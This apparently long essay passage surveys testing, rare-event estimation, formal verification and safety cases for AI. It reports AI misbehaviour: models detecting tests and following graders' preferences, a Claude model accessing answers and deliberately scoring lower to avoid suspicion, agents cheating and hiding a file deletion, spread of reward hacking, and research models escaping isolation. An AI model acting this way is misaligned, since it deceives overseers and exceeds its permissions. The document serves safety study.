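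Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that such requirements often exceed the state of the art. The difficulty is partly in building software that dependable, but more often in demonstrating that it is.

Looking inside the software doesn't avoid the problem. For example, engineers can write two versions of a program separately and run them side by side. If each fails once in 100,000 uses and the failures are independent, both would fail together once in ten billion uses. But programmers may make the same mistakes on the same hard cases, so the failures may not be independent. Confirming a joint failure rate that low would take about 30 billion tests.

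According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in that a developer can run many copies at once. For a model used 100 million times a day, 300 million test answers amount to three days' output. Judging all those answers reliably is harder than generating them. Each round of fine-tuning also produces a new model, so the count of clean tests restarts at zero unless the developer can justify carrying over the old evidence.

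### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Testers can learn more from each query by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour. A model may refuse a request in every test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying. If testers specify the exact harmful answer, they can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities without waiting for it to appear.

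The method extrapolates from the riskiest queries in the test. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

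They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

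The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling answers repeatedly and counting an answer as a success if it contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt and forecast the highest probability that the model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off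 by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no tested prompt had yet made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

Many small risks can add up even if no single query is especially dangerous. The method can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries, but its forecasts from 1,000 test queries are off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

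The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They also assume that the riskiest real queries are more extreme versions of the riskiest tested ones. A hidden trigger violates the second assumption, because queries without the trigger may give no sign of what happens with it. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the number of queries they tested, but they note that deployed models process billions of queries a day. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, when developers can use real queries and correct the forecast as evidence comes in.

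### Estimating the chance of one rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to measure very small probabilities directly. They fed random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as Python code or Spanish words, to small models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often each chosen token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, which they established from about 4.3 billion random samples, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so random sampling would probably not find even one example.

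The more successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Say an output has a one-in-a-million chance, and the new distribution makes the inputs that cause it 10,000 times more likely. The output then appears in about 1% of samples, and counting each appearance as 1/10,000 of an event recovers the original probability. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find a good distribution. The gradients show how changing each input token would affect the model's score for the target token.

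Their other approach uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before choosing a token. One method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines parts from different inputs as though they were independent. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so 65,000 samples become more than four billion. This method beat random sampling but did worse than importance sampling.

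Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if the search finds no input that causes the output, which is a serious weakness for safety work. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function whose outputs look random. No practical search could find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the function as random makes the output's probability easy to calculate. Theorems also show that some behaviours planted in a model cannot be detected by any efficient test that only observes the model's inputs and outputs.

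Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. The recombination method avoided estimates of zero but overestimated the rarest probabilities, because it treated uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be.

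Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a set of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies and slightly alters the rest, and repeats. If one activation in ten passes each stage, nine stages correspond to a probability of one in a billion. The method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer screening for catastrophes might prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

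These experiments used tiny models, random inputs and single-token outputs, whereas the harms that worry developers usually involve long answers or many actions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends importance sampling to complete answers to a fixed query. It makes a model more harmful by adding a vector to its activations, samples answers from this altered version, and reweights them to estimate how often the original model would write them. To keep the two models' answers similar, the method can use the altered model for only the first few tokens and then switch to the original. Parulekar and Liu report that the method needs far fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it still depends on the altered model producing the harmful answers.

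### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations fail if a model behaves differently in tests than in use. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Then only about 100 of 10,000 clean tests are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean results can limit its failure rate in use. A KL divergence measured on the same prompts has the same weakness.

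Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model may learn to do what it expects its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions, so passing a test is no evidence about which kind it is.

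To separate the two, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

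They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when they said it rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A tester who saw only the 9% might conclude that the late version was more honest than the early one. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely during training, on average, to follow the grader's supposed preferences in programming style over those of users or leadership. The trend was weak or uncertain in some of these evaluations.

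These results come from intermediate versions without safety training, so they don't show how often released models behave this way. Højmark and colleagues also collected examples of models that treated the experiment as a test. One model chose what users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and submitted the code that users preferred. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so the examples show that models can behave this way but not how often they do.

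A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it is thinking about the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. They also cite a case where a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

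Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is, because the model may seem to have solved a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

A model can behave differently in use than in a test even if it doesn't recognise the test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A failure rate measured on single agents could therefore be far too low for a team,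 and the failures would come in clusters, which the zero-failure formula doesn't account for.

Wu and Hilton suggest a way to use rare-event estimation on a model that behaves well only in tests. Testers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give nonzero probability to anything the model might meet in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action over the whole distribution. Real situations might make up only a minute fraction of it, so the estimate would have to be accurate at extremely low probabilities. The definition of catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident on a meaningless input.

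### Where testing works well

Tests are much better at finding common failures and comparing models. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. For its cheating benchmark, the tracker lists 20 models and the share of runs in which each cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

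Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The gap between the best and worst models is too wide to be plausibly due to chance, and a company choosing an agent can act on it without knowing why the models differ.

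Small differences near the top mean less. If a model cheated once in 125 independent runs, five in each of 25 scenarios, its measured rate would be 0.8%, with a 95% upper limit of about 3.7%. Such a test couldn't reliably separate GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1%. Repeated runs of the same scenario also provide little evidence about new ones. A model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios, however many times the testers repeated each one.

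Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It also runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards, which brings the tests closer to what a determined attacker would do. In the November 2026 competition, participants broke the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of breaking even the most resistant model.

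Direct tests can also show large differences between closely related models. In Google's Gemini 4 family, Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%. A developer can run the same scenarios on a model before and after fine-tuning, and a change of that size would show up in a few hundred runs.

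## Guaranteed Safe AI: the proposal to require proof

Tests can find common failures and rank models, but no practical number of tests can show that a catastrophe is rarer than one in a billion uses. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that once a system passes some threshold of risk or capability, its developer should have to demonstrate that it is safe, with stronger evidence than tests provide. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the paper's 17 authors.

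"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" gives several reasons why testing alone is not enough. Testers may overlook a serious fault or a planted backdoor. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. The paper also cites the history of bridge building. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

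Dalrymple and colleagues accept that extensive testing can support a numerical claim. In their example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver's help, and they conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. The zero-failure formula gives a weaker bound, a 95% upper limit of three failures per million miles. Even that limit no longer applies if conditions change, for instance if other drivers learn to drive aggressively around autonomous cars.

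### World model, specification and verifier

Under the proposal, a guaranteed safe system has a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the yearly probability of some harm. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and others can check this certificate. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err towards overestimating the danger.

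Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
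| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Automated search that also uses internal states |
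| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

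Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The benchmarks described in the last section mostly reach level 2 or 3.

### One assistant, two specifications

Suppose a pharmacy chain fine-tunes a chatbot to answer questions about medicines, and wants a guarantee that its advice will poison a customer in at most one conversation in ten million. The world model would have to predict what people do after reading any possible answer, which other medicines they take, and how their bodies respond. The specification would have to define when advice has caused a poisoning, including in cases where the customer would have taken the overdose anyway. The verifier would have to bound the probability of such a poisoning over every possible conversation with a network of billions of weights. No one can currently build any of these parts to the required standard.

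The chain could choose a narrower guarantee. Suppose the chatbot can suggest a dose only by filling in a form, and a separate program displays the dose only if it is no higher than the maximum in an approved table for the customer's stated age and weight. The specification is then that the program never displays a dose above that maximum. The world model needs to cover little more than the form, the table and the computer, and engineers can verify the program with existing methods.

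The proof for this program doesn't depend on the network, so it still holds after any amount of fine-tuning, whatever the KL divergence from the base model. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a verifier that can check each output before it takes effect, regardless of how the developer produced the AI.

But the narrower guarantee covers only the displayed dose. A customer may enter the wrong weight, the table may contain an error, or the chatbot may write in its free text that an extra tablet is harmless. Extending the guarantee to that text brings back all the difficulties of the first version.

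### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves use a chatbot that must never give harmful advice as an example of a requirement that is hard to specify. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its network. A measurable proxy for harm may work in ordinary use but fail once a system optimises against it, as proxy rewards do.

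Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so it isn't enough for a specification to require that everything the chatbot provides be true. The developer also can't know whether the user will post an answer on social media, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger.

Defenders of the proposal reply that many useful specifications are much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples such as computers that no one can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do.

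In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, one of the 17, argues that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another commenter answers that this works for proving that a program does what it must, but not for proving that it causes no harm elsewhere. For example, a program might send an innocent-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might affect.

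Omohundro then explains that he mainly wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. This goal is more achievable because engineers can specify what a power station's software must never do without predicting what an attacker will try. But it leaves the AI's own conduct largely unconstrained, and critics in the discussion point out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure.

### Modelling the world accurately enough

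Dickson's main example of an impossible world model is one that would predict whether a DNA sequence could harm people. In 2022 researchers simulated a minimal cell, much simpler than a human one, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may act on it for years. The measurements needed to build such a model are also lacking. A team at Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

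A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that nobody proposed simulating whole bodies, and that a synthesiser could check for specific dangerous products. This is a fair description of the narrow proposal, but Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an agent that verifies that a given sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set bound. Dickson's objection does apply to that agent. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also considers such biological models far beyond the state of the art.

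The proposal handles complexity by including uncertainty in the model. The world model can list the things each person might do, and safety is then required in every case, much as the pessimistic imitator described earlier guards against every plausible hypothesis. But if the list for the pharmacy's customers includes misreading a correct answer and taking ten tablets, no useful answer will meet the requirement, and if the list omits that mistake, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

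Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an AI's ability to predict the world does not give people a model they can read and audit, and a system can do great damage by acting on a poor model.

A simple formula shows how errors in the world model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least

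(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million, this is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps. ε has to come from observation, and reaching a given limit takes as many clean observations for the world model as it would take clean tests for an AI system. A proof can still reduce testing, because one well-tested world model can serve many AI systems, but the guarantee is no stronger than the evidence for that model.

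### Proofs and physical systems

Even a correct proof about software covers only part of a physical system. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. According to Dickson, the tool ruled out certain internal faults in the program, but not a defective transistor or a failed landing. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis, software accounts for around 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

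The proposal's definition also accepts a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, so Dickson overstates the goal by describing it as a guaranteed failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that check the world model against events while the system runs, and a trustworthy backup that can take over when the model and events disagree. These precautions help if the mismatch appears before the harm occurs.

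A user also needs to know that the proof applies to the system they are using. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the company is running the model described in the certificate. Dickson concludes that proofs would require continuous inspections, which companies may refuse. Fine-tuning makes this harder, because a proof about a model's weights no longer applies once the weights change.

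### Proofs about small networks

Researchers have proved facts about the behaviour of whole networks, but only very small ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These are much simpler versions of the networks in language models. They were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove each network's accuracy by trying them all.

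To find shorter proofs, the team worked out how the networks solve the task. A network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next smaller one, then copies the number with the most attention. The team also proved that if a network of this type answers correctly on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must answer correctly on the sequences that combine them. A proof therefore needs to check far fewer cases.

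| Type of proof | Average accuracy proved | Approximate calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simple sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use approximations based on how the network works | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a technique for combining uneven terms | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, but it allows errors on up to one in every 21 inputs. This bound is useful for measuring accuracy but too loose to rule out rare harms. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes also using such proofs to test explanations of a network, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

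The method has trouble with small errors that accumulate. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the leftover errors combined, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true value, too loose to prove anything about the network's accuracy. Errors can grow more in deeper networks. If worst-case reasoning only doubled the possible error at each layer, 60 layers would multiply it by about 10¹⁸.

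Testing a language model on every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behavior, which may be accurate but are not guarantees. Wu and Hilton took this approach when they recombined activations to estimate the probability of rare outputs.

### Limited certificates for language models

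Some methods do give guarantees for full-size language models, by proving a property of a filter around the model. One of them, erase-and-check, defends against attackers who add a string of nonsense to the end of a harmful request so that a safety filter misses it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the request as received and on every version with one to d tokens removed from the end, and blocks the request if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so erase-and-check blocks the disguised request whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

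The certificate's guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy. If the filter misses 5% of plainly worded harmful requests, up to 5% of the disguised ones can also get through. With d = 20, each request goes through 21 checks, which may multiply the false alarm rate by up to 21. The proof also doesn't cover rewording, which made a small Qwen model far more compliant in the audit described earlier.

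Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can certify how often a filter misses harmful answers. The developer collects 999 harmful answers, has a classifier score each one for danger, and sets the blocking threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the next harmful answer comes from the same distribution, the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, although such a classifier will block many harmless answers.

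Fine-tuning can break the assumption that harmful answers come from the same distribution as before. The density ratio determines how much the guarantee weakens. If no harmful answer makes up more than five times its previous share of all harmful answers, the miss rate is at most 5%. A small KL divergence gives no comparable limit, so the developer would usually have to collect new examples and set the threshold again.

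### Machine-checked software

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced much further. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Gross and Agrawal also worked on this project, a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem.

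The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, a test program will finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could establish the same thing.

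OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. People can trust the proofs without trusting Claude, because a separate program checks every step, and such a checker can be small enough for people to read in full.

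These proofs concern how the libraries behave. They are not evidence about how Claude behaves, and would not be even if Claude had also written the libraries. A model can write a correct proof and then flatter a user or cheat on its next task. For this reason, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software as a useful product, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

A proof may also leave out something important about the software. For example, a library proven never to crash can still return a wrong answer. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part of verification is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the field but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean many different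 things by "verified".

AI has already made finding proofs far easier. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and that forecast has held up. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help as much with modelling and specification. The software results are evidence about proofs much more than about modelling or specification.

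### Joining a theorem to tested assumptions

A developer who can't prove that a model is safe might still prove part of the argument and test the rest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate. One copy of the model answers a question, another looks for flaws in the answer, and a judge decides which argued better.

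The argument depends on four claims:

- the agent has become good at debate;
- an agent that is good at debate is mostly honest;
- the agent will not become much less honest in use;
- the company's work can tolerate some errors.

In support of the second claim, theorists have proved that honesty is a winning strategy for an ideal player in certain debate games. To apply this result to a real agent, the company needs evidence that its judges are reliable enough and that training has come close to the best strategy. The sketch also requires a guarantee about exploration, because an agent might avoid trying honest arguments during training and so never learn that they win. For the third claim, the company continues training the agent while it is in use. The argument does not depend on the agent staying close to the base model, because fine-tuning is supposed to make the agent honest.

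The fourth claim depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the agent gives false answers 1% of the time and a project needs 1,000 answers. If the errors are independent, about ten answers will be false, and the chance of more than 30 is below one in a million. But an agent that is honest throughout 99 projects and lies throughout the hundredth has the same average error rate. The company would need evidence against such coordinated dishonesty, which is hard to get if the agent can tell tests from real work.

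Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". The argument is useful because it shows which assumptions need more research or testing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries.

### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The largest public test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", by showing that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine teams would develop methods for such guarantees (*Oxford researchers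 awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

In November 2025 the programme cancelled the phase that would have developed specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow, and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway.

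ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan relied on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA said rapid progress had disproved. The existing projects could continue to their scheduled end.

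Nora Ammann, another of the 17, now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, states that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The thesis also lists two of the critics' concerns as open problems: people must be able to audit the specifications and assumptions behind a proof, and confirm that the proof applies to the actual system.

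As of December 2026, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, under a programme due to end in late 2027. The projects' targets range from code on millions of Android devices to software that confines AI agents. If verified, such software could limit what an agent can access no matter how its developer fine-tunes it, but it would not make the agent's permitted actions safe.

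## OpenAI's safety cases of 2026 and the burden of proof

Developers who cannot prove that a model is safe can still write down why they believe it is and let others challenge the reasoning. Safety engineers call such a document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for the safety cases its teams should write before large reinforcement-learning runs. Any such guidelines have to specify who must produce the evidence and what happens if nobody can.

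### Evidence before training

OpenAI had a recent reason to ask for evidence early. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, a research model that the company did not plan to release escaped its isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, mainly covered externally deployed models and covered internal use only for some risks.

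OpenAI's first response, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and begin requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale.

A developer who relies on the smaller runs infers one model's behaviour from another's, which is also the difficulty with relying on a small KL divergence. The inference may be good, but no theorem supports it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, names "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and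 presents its guidelines as a first step.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the reporter 卜, sets out what the training team must show before starting or continuing a frontier run. The safety case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.

For alignment, people and software review the training data, and the team adjusts the graders that score the model's answers. AI agents look for faulty training environments and repair them, so that the model cannot earn a high score by exploiting a flaw. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently during them, because that would undermine the rest of the evidence. For containment, the team isolates the model behind several layers of security and keeps attacking them to find weaknesses.

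Monitoring must have high recall, meaning that it catches a large share of misbehaviour. OpenAI had described such a system in August. Classifiers read the model's internal activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company estimated that the system added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

卜 describes the recall requirement as measurable, but only for known kinds of misbehaviour. If testers plant 300 examples of a known trick and the monitor catches them all, the zero-failure formula gives a miss rate for that trick of at most about 1%. A model that repeats the trick is then very likely to trip the monitor eventually. This limit does not apply to a trick that nobody thought to plant, which the monitor might miss every time.

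### Dissent, veto and automatic pause

Once the safety case is complete, another team member writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. 卜 reports that any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company counts this in performance reviews.

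The experts who had doubts about the GPT-4o update had no such role. Even so, the dissenter can only demand a reply, not stop the run.

The veto makes stopping a run easier than proceeding. If three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw and judge independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will notice it. But they will also stop more sound runs than a single reviewer would. If each wrongly rejects one sound run in ten, about 27% of sound runs will fail the review. Real reviewers are less independent, since they read the same document and work for the company that wants the run.

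Both safeguards also depend on people feeling free to object. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme, and Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote the paper that interpreted the KL penalty as Bayesian updating. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urge the company to keep its public commitment to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI accused the researchers of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out.

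The guidelines also require a training run to pause automatically if the monitor raises a priority alert and nobody acknowledges it within a set time. The company must be ready to pause every affected run at once if a new discovery, such as a security hole, might invalidate the safety case.

An incident eight days before publication shows a limit of the first rule. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. A pause for unanswered alerts would not have stopped the agent sooner, because somebody had responded promptly.

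In August, OpenAI set a stricter rule for its highest-priority alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The company's systems now also stop a job automatically when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

### From research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the requirement for evidence to the rest of a model's lifecycle. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review assesses both the model and its safeguards.

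| Stage | Where the model works | Evidence before it enters the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolation, for training and tests | The safety case for the training run |
| Internal deployment | In employees' daily work, with access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model |
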